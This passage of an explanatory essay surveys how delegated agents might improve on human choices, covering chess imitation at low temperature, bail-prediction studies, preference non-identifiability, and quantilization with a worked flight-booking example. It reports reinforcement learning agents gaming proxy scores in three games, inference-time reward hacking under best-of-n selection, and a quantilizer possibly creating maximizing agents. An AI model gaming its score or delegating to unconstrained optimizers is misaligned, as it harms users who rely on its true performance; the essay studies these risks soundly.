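Modern AI models can become consistent in a simpler way. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or move, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. The program usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one of two options has a probability of 60%, that rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.1. Near zero, the model always picks the most probable option.

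In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this setting to test whether an imitator can outplay everyone it learned from. They trained each model on games from the chess website Lichess, using only players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only to predict the next symbol in the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being given the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

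At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They gained most of their advantage in a few positions. In games played by the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. If so, a good move will usually be more common than any particular blunder.

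They also prove that exact matching could not have done this. If a model copies a group of players in equal proportions, its expected result is the average of theirs,

$$R(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

where $R(f_i)$ is the expected result of player $i$ and $k$ is the number of players. An average can't exceed the best of the numbers that go into it. To beat the best player, the model has to depart from the group's choice distribution.

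The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players make more similar moves, and so share more of their mistakes. They found less variety in these players' moves, although they could measure it only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human could devise.

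*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how shared mistakes affect a language model trained on the writing of simulated experts, who described a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, where it always gives its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, where it samples answers according to their probability, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The correct answer could be the most likely one without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives.

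Since real people often share misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who each knew a different subject. A model trained on their writing can still outperform all of them if the experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. Travel records may be somewhat similar, since people who know a route well take it more often and leave more records of it.

Pooling people's choices causes a problem for a delegated agent that it does not cause in chess. Practically all chess players want to win, so differences between their moves in a given position mostly reflect skill. Travellers also want different things, so an agent that gave everyone the most popular ticket would remove their preferences along with their errors. People with unusual tastes would do worse than if the agent had copied their own choices.

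### Learning from how choices turned out

Records of outcomes can reveal biases that are hidden in a log of choices, and bail decisions show how much an algorithm might improve on human judgment. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

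These estimates were hard to make because nobody knows which of the jailed defendants would have committed crimes if released. The released defendants may also be a poor guide to the jailed ones, because a judge may have released someone for a good reason that isn't in the file.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on the near-random way courts assign cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If both see a similar mix of people, researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, have the algorithm jail the ten it rates as riskiest, and compare the crimes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers don't have to guess what they would have done.

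A booking agent's records have the same gap, because they contain no outcomes for tickets that the user didn't buy. Suppose a user buys self-transfer tickets only when the forecast is good. The log will show cheap flights and hardly any missed connections. If an agent learned from that log and booked self-transfers all winter, the user would miss more connections because of bad weather.

An outcome measure can also leave out things the decision-maker cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, which a prediction of crime in general would miss. They checked both and report that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. It is therefore unlikely that the algorithm gained by sacrificing either concern. Such a check covers only the concerns that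 someone has thought to measure, so the algorithm could still do worse on others.

The algorithm can be useful without replacing every judge. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. A developer with evidence like this could correct only the decisions where such mistakes occur. Likewise, a booking agent could override a user only on the kinds of trip where the user's choices had turned out badly.

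### One choice, several explanations

Some decisions in the bail study could be called mistakes because hardly anyone disputes that crime is bad and that jailing people is costly. It is much less clear what would count as a mistake in choosing a restaurant or a flight. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can never settle which choices are mistakes.

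Suppose a user always buys a cheap ticket with a long layover instead of a more expensive direct one, and the booking site always lists the layover ticket first. Here are four explanations of this behaviour, with invented values.

| Explanation | Value of layover ticket | Value of direct ticket | How the user chooses | Best ticket for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | 1 | 0 | Takes the better ticket | Layover |
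| Habit | 0 | 1 | Takes the first ticket listed | Direct |
| Perversity | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse ticket | Direct |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | Takes the first ticket listed | Either |

Every explanation predicts the user's choices perfectly, but an agent that accepted thrift would buy a different ticket from one that accepted habit. More observations would help a little. If the site changed the order and the user switched to the direct ticket, that would rule out thrift. But the choices would then also fit a user who likes to buy whatever the site lists first, perhaps because they trust its rankings. No choice could rule out perversity without also ruling out thrift, because a person who wants the opposite of what thrifty people want, and always chooses the worst option by their own standard, behaves exactly like a thrifty person in every situation.

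Armstrong and Mindermann prove in general that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values. They call the rule that leads from a person's values to their behaviour a planner. For any values and any behaviour, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the values and produce that behaviour anyway. They assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person more would teach it nothing.

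An agent that has no idea which explanation is right can't protect the user very well. If it always buys the layover ticket, it may lose one point of value, the full difference between the two tickets. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average whether thrift or habit is the right explanation, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an agent does, there are values under which it loses at least half of the most that any agent could lose under any values.

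Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well, but this rule does not reliably exclude absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, which sets a minimum length. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum, such as that the person values nothing and just behaves that way, or that whatever they do is exactly what they want. Turning a sensible explanation into its perverse opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the values and one on the planner.

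A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible explanations are longer, but do not prove it. Even if sensible explanations were short, simplicity would still not distinguish them from their opposites.

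The result also affects the agent that always takes the user's favourite. That agent needs no measure of outcomes, but it assumes that people choose what they want more often than they choose anything else. This assumption is reasonable, but no log can confirm it.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring people's preferences is hopeless, since people judge each other's preferences and irrationality all the time and often agree. Observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations isn't enough to reach these judgments, so people must share further assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. A developer could build such assumptions into an agent.

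A common assumption is that people make random errors but choose better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is its value to the person, so the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An agent that relies on this assumption can allow for random errors, but it will mistake a biased choice for a preference if the person makes it often enough.

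A developer can add assumptions about particular biases. Suppose a user buys the layover ticket 80% of the time when it is at the top of the page, but only 40% of the time when the direct ticket is there. If the place on the page shouldn't matter, the developer can treat its effect as a bias and separate it from the user's preference by averaging the two logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right) \approx 0.49.$$

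The user prefers the layover ticket by 0.49 and would choose it about 62% of the time if position had no effect. An agent could buy it with some confidence based on this estimate, but the estimate assumes that position is irrelevant, which would be false for a user who relies on the site to put dependable airlines first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that an agent with a wrong model of someone's values can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

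Another reply is to ask people what they want. This can work well when users know their goals but are bad at finding the means. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides had been arguing about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

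Hammond and Adelman didn't need to know anyone's exact priorities, because the new bullet improved on the old one in both respects. Similarly, a booking agent can improve on the user's usual ticket when another is cheaper, faster, and equally comfortable and reliable. It only needs to know that the user likes cheap and fast flights. If the other ticket is cheaper but slower, the agent also needs to know how the user weighs money against time.

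An agent could learn more by asking people to reflect on their choices. It could point out that the user has taken the long layover on eight of their last ten trips and ask whether they are happy with that. A user who had never noticed the direct flight would probably say so. But people's considered answers can change too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their views on the rational way to choose between gambles after hearing arguments about it. They also cite research in which the order of the questions affected what people said about their own values. An agent that controls which arguments its user hears could therefore influence the answer it gets.

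These replies are enough to deal with the Saturday ticket. The user would call it a mistake with or without reflection, and no plausible assumption about human error would let us count it as a preference. The replies are less useful for a cautious person like Kate, who books the restaurant that is certain to have a table. Whether her caution is an error depends on her own judgment, which might change from day to day.

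### Trusting an agent with different aims

An agent that tries to improve on its user's choices will probably be somewhat wrong about what the user wants. It may still be worth using, just as a good financial adviser can be worth paying despite liking high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this is so by comparing the agent's knowledge, how close its values are to the user's, and its "reach", meaning the options it has and the situations it gets into.

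In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she would always open it and get 2 on average. Bob can first look into another box and rule out one of the three numbers. If he shared Alice's values and chose for her, she would average about 2.33. But half the time, opening the box is worth 4 more to him than to her, and half the time it is worth 3 less. With these values, his choices would give her about 1.92 on average. Bob's knowledge would raise Alice's average by about 0.33, but his different values would lower it by about 0.42, so she should choose for herself.

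If Bob's values were a little closer to hers, she should let him choose. But this conclusion applies only to a known kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues also ask when a user should trust an agent with every decision that might come up. Even if the agent shares the user's values, the user must be willing to defer to it completely, so that on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least $t$, the user expects the same. If their values may differ, then on learning what the agent believes and wants, the user must agree with its preferences between all possible acts. Otherwise, the agent would do worse than the user on some possible decision.

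An agent can do better than its user without being any wiser if it has access to better options. In another example, Alice can choose from only three boxes, while Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. If each faces one of their boxes at random, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9, although they have the same knowledge and values. Alice would gain on average by having Bob act for her, even if he kept 1 of the proceeds. A booking agent with access to fares that the user can't find might be worth using for the same reason. But wider access can also do harm, since an agent may get into high-stakes negotiations that its user would never have entered.

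Herrmann and colleagues' method of scoring agents can mislead when the two sets of options differ. In a third example, a cautious Bob charges $50 to decide whether Alice should open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would never open it on her own. Bob's choices would earn her about $23 on average before the fee, so she would lose money on average by hiring him. Herrmann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that she should hire him, because their score counts every avoided loss as a gain, and the fee makes the losses that Bob avoids look larger. Comparing what Alice ends up with in each case shows that she should not.

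To apply any version of this test, users need a realistic idea of how an agent will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, found that people tend not to have one. Their subjects made choices involving risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy, then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose for a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual subjects also tended to expect the model to choose as they themselves had. Those with more experience of AI made no better predictions.

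Newer models may choose differently from GPT-4o, perhaps in ways closer to what people expect. But He and colleagues think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto AI, because people with different tastes expect different choices from the same model. Their theoretical analysis shows that users who make this mistake can delegate too much, and that a better agent can leave them worse off.

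Suppose a user's loss from delegating a task is the square of the distance between the agent's choice and the ideal one, and the user expects the agent to be only half as far off as it is. Doing the task personally gives the user a loss of 5. If the agent is off by 5, the user expects a loss of $2.5^2 = 6.25$ from delegating and does the task personally. If developers improve the agent so that it is off by only 4, the user expects a loss of $2^2 = 4$ and delegates. The actual loss is then 16, more than three times the loss from doing the task personally.

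## Quantilization, or sampling from the best of what people do

A developer who can't tell how far a proxy score departs from what is good for the user can still limit the harm from the difference. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does this by picking at random from the highest-scoring choices that people already make.

MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked on the idea, calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing, or settling for any action that scores well enough. Suppose a satisficer has to make $10,000 on the stock market and can do so either by ordinary trading or by a scheme that crashes the market. Both are good enough, so it has no reason to prefer ordinary trading. A quantilizer would rarely crash the market, because people rarely do.

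### The top fifth of a user's tickets

Let $H(a)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$, and let $q$ be a number above 0 and no greater than 1. To build a $q$-quantilizer, list the actions from the highest proxy score to the lowest, and go down the list until their human probabilities add up to $q$. The quantilizer takes each action in this group with probability

$$Q(a) = \frac{H(a)}{q}$$

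and never takes any action below it. If only part of the last action's probability fits into the group, the quantilizer counts only that part.

In the four-ticket example, D has the highest score and the user buys it 1% of the time. C has the second-highest score and the user buys it 19% of the time. Together they make up the top 20% of the user's choices, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ buys D on 5% of trips and C on the other 95%. Its expected score is $0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 10 = 3.35$. If D has a hidden cost of 10, the expected hidden cost is 0.5 and the user nets 2.85, which is better than the 1.67 from matching and the 0 from maximizing. The table shows the results for other values of $q$.

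| $q$ | Tickets booked | Score | Net if D's hidden cost is 10 | Net if D's hidden cost is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the user books | 1.77 | 1.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | B 60%, C 38%, D 2% | 2.54 | 2.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | C 95%, D 5% | 3.35 | 2.85 | −1.65 |
| 0.1 | C 90%, D 10% | 3.70 | 2.70 | −6.30 |
| 0.01 | D 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | −90.00 |

When $q$ is 1, the top fraction includes everything and the quantilizer is a matching agent. When $q$ is close to 0, it maximizes the score over the things people ever do. In this example, it always buys D when $q$ is 0.01 or less. An ordinary maximizer differs because it might choose something no person would. If the airline offered a fifth ticket that scored 50 but that the user would never buy, a maximizer would buy it, but a quantilizer never would, however small its $q$.

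If D's hidden cost is 100, the quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ does worse than the matching agent. It beats both the matching agent and the maximizer only when that cost is between 7 and 39.5. A developer who knew the cost could choose $q$ accordingly, but could also just include the cost in the score and have the agent maximize that.

*Embedded Agency (2019)*, an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes the quantile as a knob that seems to improve performance as a developer turns it, but also increases the risk until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. The flight example has this pattern. As $q$ falls, the score the developer sees keeps rising. The user's net, which the developer can't see, rises only until $q$ reaches 0.2 if D's hidden cost is 10, and never rises if that cost is 100.

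### A limit on hidden cost

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple in it. If the heap has 100 apples, the chance of picking the rotten one is 1%. If the rotten one looks delicious and someone first narrows the choice to the 20 best-looking apples, the chance rises to 5%. It can rise further only if the person narrows the choice further.

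In the same way, a quantilizer never makes any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the human. If $c(a)$ is the hidden cost of an action, and no hidden cost is negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{H(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a H(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the human's. The limit is ten times if it picks from the top 10% of actions and a hundred times if it picks from the top 1%. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which actions are harmful. In the flight example, the human's expected hidden cost is 0.1 and the quantilizer's is 0.5, exactly five times as much, because the one harmful ticket also has the highest score.

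Taylor also proved that no agent can score higher than a quantilizer under the same limit. Suppose a developer requires an agent's expected hidden cost to be at most five times the user's, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. An agent that bought any ticket more than five times as often as the user would break this rule if that ticket were the only harmful one. The agent can therefore buy D on at most 5% of trips and C on at most 95%. To get the highest score, it buys as much D as the rule allows and then buys C for the remaining trips, which is what the quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ does.

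The rule also forbids the best agent in this example, which always buys C. That agent buys C about 5.3 times as often as the user does, which would be too often if C were the harmful ticket. C is harmless, but the developer doesn't know that, so the user loses a little by having an agent that guards against the risk that C is harmful.

In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor reaches the same design by imagining an opponent. The developer knows only that, averaged over the things people usually do, the proxy score doesn't overestimate the true value by much. The opponent chooses where the overestimates fall, to make the agent's choices turn out as badly as possible. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action does poorly, because the opponent can put a huge overestimate on that action without changing the human average much. For some value of $q$, a quantilizer is the best strategy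 against this opponent.

That value depends on how much hidden harm the user's own choices do. If their average hidden cost is $k$, a quantilizer guarantees the user a net score of at least its expected score minus $k/q$. For the four tickets, the best guarantee comes from buying D every time when $k$ is below 0.07, from $q = 0.2$ when $k$ is between 0.07 and 0.27, from $q = 0.5$ when $k$ is between 0.27 and 0.77, and from matching the user above that. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing when no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result, which happens here once $k$ exceeds 1.77, the average score of the user's own bookings.

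A developer would have trouble estimating $k$. If one trip in ten thousand ended in a 5,000-point disaster, that would add 0.5 to the average, but a log of several hundred trips would probably not include one. The limit of $1/q$ times the human level would still hold, but the developer wouldn't know the human level.

### When hidden effects can also be good

The derivation assumes that the proxy score never leaves out anything good. Carey dropped this assumption and asked which agent could guarantee its user the most when the hidden part of an action's value can be positive or negative. He assumed only that people's own choices have an average hidden effect no worse than $-k$. The reasoning is that people who forget to mention a requirement will usually still meet it in their own choices. For example, a user who never tells an agent to avoid long layovers will mostly book flights without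 them.

The answer depends on how large hidden benefits and hidden harms can be. In the table, $U$ is the proxy score, and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ and $\mathbb{E}_H$ are averages over the quantilizer's and the human's choices. The largest hidden benefit any action can have is $b$, and the largest hidden harm is $c$.

| Hidden effects | Agent with the best guarantee | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at most $b$, harm unlimited | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,b$ |
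| Harm at most $c$, benefit unlimited | Maximizer or matching agent | The larger of $\max U - c$ and $\mathbb{E}_H[U] - k$ |
| Both unlimited | Matching agent | $\mathbb{E}_H[U] - k$ |

When benefits have a limit but harms don't, the earlier argument still works if we replace the hidden cost with the amount by which each action falls short of the best possible hidden effect, $b$. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most $k + b$ for the human, so it averages at most $(k+b)/q$ for the quantilizer, which gives the formula in the table.

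Even small hidden benefits can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose that $k$ is 0.1, as before, but that a ticket might have a hidden benefit of up to $b = 1$, perhaps because the user enjoys the view on that route. If every other ticket had a hidden benefit of 1, D could do 109 points of harm and the user's average hidden effect would still be only $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 109 = -0.1$. The quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ would buy D five times as often, for an average hidden effect of $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 109 = -4.5$ and a net of −1.15. Matching, which is formally a quantilizer with $q = 1$, would still net 1.67. For these four tickets, matching has the best guarantee whenever $k$ and $b$ add up to more than 0.77.

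MIRI reports that Taylor found a related weakness. Quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If the large benefits and large harms of people's actions cancel out, a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

When harms have a limit but benefits don't, a quantilizer with $q$ below 1 does worse than a maximizer. The opponent can give every action in the quantilizer's top fraction the maximum harm, then offset that harm in the human average by giving hidden benefits to actions the quantilizer never takes. With $q = 0.2$, for instance, C and D would both do maximum harm, while A and B would have hidden benefits. The quantilizer therefore guarantees only its average score minus the maximum harm, $c$. The maximizer faces the same worst-case harm but has a higher score. If $c$ is 5, the maximizer guarantees 5, matching guarantees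 1.67, and the quantilizer guarantees −1.65. If $c$ is 10, the maximizer guarantees 0 and matching becomes the best choice. Carey also proves that no other mixture of matching and maximizing can guarantee more than the better of the two.

When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact matching guarantees anything. Any other agent takes some action more often than the human does and another less often. The opponent can make the first action terrible and the second wonderful, so that the effects cancel out for the human but not for the agent. Suppose D has a hidden harm of 5,000 points and A has a hidden benefit of 100. The user buys A fifty times as often as D, so the two effects average to zero. The quantilizer never buys A and buys D on one trip in twenty, so it loses the user an average of 250 points per trip. Doubling both hidden effects would double this loss, so the loss has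 no limit.

Booking a flight seems closest to the case where a quantilizer does best, because a ticket is more likely to have a serious hidden flaw than a large hidden benefit. But that case also requires the hidden benefits to be small, and a proxy score that mostly reflects price may leave out a lot that is good about an expensive ticket. An agent that runs a business or negotiates for a government could cause large hidden harms or benefits, so it is closer to the case where only matching has a guarantee.

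Even when hidden benefits are impossible, an agent that ever does something people never do could cause unlimited hidden harm, because the human average doesn't include that action. Carey points out that this problem affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the probability that a person chooses any exact one is zero. An agent that always picks the one angle with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human driving could therefore do unlimited harm. A quantilizer avoids this by picking at random from a range of angles.

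### Three games with misleading scores

Carey tested quantilizers on three video games where the proxy score was misleading:

- In Mountain Car, the player has to drive out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy score rewarded being far to the right. The records were the experimenter's own 901 attempts.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to travel far without falling. The proxy score was how far it leaned forward at the ankle, on average. Carey lists 3,835 recorded attempts, although his separate counts for the two players add up to 3,735.
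- In Video Pinball, the proxy score was the score in the game. Players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, and the true score subtracted a penalty for doing this. The 380 recorded attempts came from a public collection of human play.

To build each quantilizer, he ranked the recorded attempts by proxy score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to copy the moves in them. He compared these networks with one that copied all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy score.

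The maximizers gamed the score in all three games. In Mountain Car, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, it leaned forward until it fell over, and in Video Pinball, it trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizers in each game.

The quantilizers' results were less impressive compared with plain imitation. A quantilizer clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, and only when it copied the top 1% of attempts. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory suggests the reverse, because the quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one game of the three where the hidden part of the score can't be positive.

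The guarantee was also quite loose. It limits how badly a quantilizer can do, but doesn't ensure that it will do better than imitation. That depends on whether the people in the records who score high on the proxy also tend to play well. They did in Hopper, where players who leaned forward also tended to travel further, so copying the top attempts meant copying better players.

The small number of attempts may also have mattered. The top 1% contains about 38 attempts in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. The theory assumes that the agent has the exact human policy, but Carey notes that both the quantilizers and the imitators had only samples of human play, and that a trained network only approximates its intended distribution.

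### A hundred bookings

A delegated agent usually makes many choices. Over 100 independent bookings, a matching agent has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of buying D at least once. The quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%.

If the harm from each D ticket adds up, the limit on expected harm still holds, because the quantilizer buys five D tickets on average and the matching agent buys one. The limit fails when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose the user's employer forgives a missed connection but will fire someone who takes self-transfer flights on three trips in a row. On any three consecutive trips, the matching agent has a one in a million chance of doing this. The quantilizer's chance is one in 8,000, or 125 times as high. For a harm that takes $n$ choices, the limit rises from $1/q$ to $(1/q)^n$. MIRI says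 Taylor's paper acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A developer could restore the limit by treating a whole year of bookings as one action. The agent would simulate many possible years of the user's bookings, rank them by total score, and pick one at random from the top 20%. No sequence of tickets could then be more than five times as likely as it is for the user, so the chance of three self-transfers in a row would rise at most fivefold.

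But the agent would also lose most of its advantage. Good and bad bookings average out over a year, so the top fifth of years are not much better than the rest. With 100 trips a year, the average score would be about 1.93 per trip, compared with 3.35 for an agent that quantilizes every booking separately and 1.77 for the user. The agent would buy about two D tickets a year. If each had a hidden cost of 10, the user would net about 1.7 per trip, barely more than with matching.

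The limit also weakens if a developer builds each new quantilizer from records of the previous one's choices. Each round multiplies the limit by another $1/q$. After ten rounds with $q = 0.2$, an action could be almost ten million times as likely as it was for the original human.

A quantilizer might build or hire an agent that doesn't quantilize. *Embedded Agency* warns that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or creates other agents. In response to a similar worry, MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely hand a decision to a maximizer, because doing so would be bizarre for a person, even though it may be an effective way to get a high score. This argument depends on what people normally do. As more people let AI agents book their flights, handing a booking to a maximizer will stop being bizarre, and records of human behaviour will contain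 many examples of it.

### How much a quantilizer can achieve

Some critics doubt that a quantilizer differs much from a maximizer whose output must be very short. Picking one of $1/q$ options takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or yes-or-no answers, so picking one of eight options takes three bits. Suppose a maximizer chooses the best plan that it can write in $n$ bits. If plans are generated from random strings of bits, about one in $2^n$ will match the plan it chose, so a quantilizer that picks from the top $1/2^n$ of random plans should do about as well. The reverse also holds, because a plan from the top $1/2^n$ can be identified by its position in a long list of random plans, which takes about $n$ bits. If the critics are right, the two agents are roughly equivalent, and quantilization is just a way of limiting the length of an optimizer's output. Researchers had already considered limiting an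 AI's output and had mostly found it unsatisfactory.

The equivalence assumes that the quantilizer starts from random plans. Random letters would spell a given three-letter airport code once in 17,576 tries, so a quantilizer that started from them would need a $q$ of about 0.00006 just to choose the right airport. Its limit on hidden harm would then be 17,576 times the level of random typing. A quantilizer that starts from human bookings already goes to the right airport, so it can use its two or three bits to choose a better ticket.

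The comparison still shows how little a quantilizer can add to what people do. If a person would think of a brilliant itinerary only once in a million bookings, an agent would need a $q$ of about one in a million to book it regularly. Its hidden harm could then be up to a million times the human level. MIRI's summary gives the example of a quantilizer that looks for a cure for cancer and is unlikely to do it by increasing the rate of another fatal illness, since people would find that bizarre. But if people are just as unlikely to come up with a real cure, a quantilizer with a large $q$ won't find that either.

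In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn makes a similar criticism of quantilizers that use a language model as the reference policy. A developer could train a model on human writing, ask it how a good person would carry out a task, sample several answers and return the best. With one sample, the result is about as safe and capable as a randomly chosen good person. Taking more samples improves the answer but makes it less typical of people. The model might, for example, imitate a biologist more brilliant than any real one, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist.

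Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Taking the best of 1,000 samples also gains only about 10 bits of selection but needs 1,000 times as much computation, so he suspects that developers would do better to train a bigger model for longer. Taylor had suggested avoiding the trade-off between power and safety through targeted impact, which requires the quantilizer to keep its impact low only within a specified domain. Jermyn says he couldn't follow why this would help, but that he may have missed something.

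One commenter replied that he was making the wrong comparison. When the human data is safe and a little filtering is enough, quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that don't start from a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. The commenter was more worried that the human data might not be safe. They also suggested that developers could avoid most of the computation by training a second model on the filtered answers. Carey had done something like this in his games by training networks on the top attempts, so they then needed to produce only one move at a time.

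This reply seems right for a booking agent. The user just needs one of the better tickets they sometimes buy, not a brilliant itinerary nobody would think of. Five samples are easy to draw, and the user's existing choices are mostly safe. The criticism is more serious for people who hope to use quantilizers to make scientific discoveries, which need much more than two or three bits of improvement.

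### The best of several samples

LessWrong's *Quantilization* (last edited in December 2024) calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Its nearest relative in recent work on language models is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model generates $n$ answers and a separate reward model, trained to score answers, picks the best. An answer must be sampled to be picked, so its chance of being picked is at most $n$ times its original probability. Hidden harm is therefore at most $n$ times the original model's level, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

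Best-of-$n$ gets a lower score under this limit, as Taylor's theorem implies. If an agent drew five tickets at the user's frequencies and bought the one with the highest score, it would buy D on 4.9% of trips, C on 62.3%, B on 29.6% and A on 3.1%. Its average score would be 2.98, against 3.35 for the quantilizer. The agent would buy A or B whenever none of the five tickets it drew was C or D.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models (2025)* tested what happens as $n$ grows. In one experiment, the proxy score was accurate except at the extreme high end. The true reward eventually fell as $n$ increased, and how badly the agent gamed the score depended on how wrong the score was. A second experiment used 12,600 answers from a small language model to each of 1,000 prompts. It treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and took proxy scores from other models trained on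 that model's preferences. Whenever selecting by proxy score began to lower the true reward, the true reward had peaked at a particular number of samples. A softer version, which picks among the samples at random but favours high scores, could reach the same peak without the later decline if the experimenters set its strength correctly.

These results resemble the rise and fall of the user's net in the flight example, but the experimenters could measure the true reward and find its peak. A developer who has only a proxy score would have to guess how many samples are too many. The developer also has to choose the strength of a KL penalty, a softer method related to quantilization that lowers an agent's score for departing from the reference policy.

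*From Curiosity to Caution (2026)* changes the score instead of the sampling. A reward model tends to be accurate only for typical answers, so the method subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual:

$$\text{cautious score} = \text{proxy score} - \lambda \times \text{unusualness},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If typical answers get small penalties and atypical ones get large penalties, the cautious score should stay below the true value, and be close to it for good answers. The paper compares selection by reward model, by pessimism alone and by the two combined, on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

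A booking agent could combine this penalty with best-of-five sampling. Suppose the user buys D so rarely that the penalty moves it from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The agent would then buy D only if all five samples were D, which would happen once in ten billion trips. Its average score would fall from 2.98 to 2.62, but its average hidden cost would almost vanish. If D's hidden cost were 100, the user would net 2.62, compared with −1.92 from ordinary best-of-five. The fivefold limit would hold even if the penalty were wrong, since the agent would still have to choose from five of the user's own tickets.

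The penalty works here because the harmful ticket is also the unusual one. If the user often bought self-transfer tickets, D would look typical and keep its high score. If D were instead a good, cheap ticket that the user had only recently discovered, the cautious agent would almost never buy it.

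## Penalizing departure from a human policy

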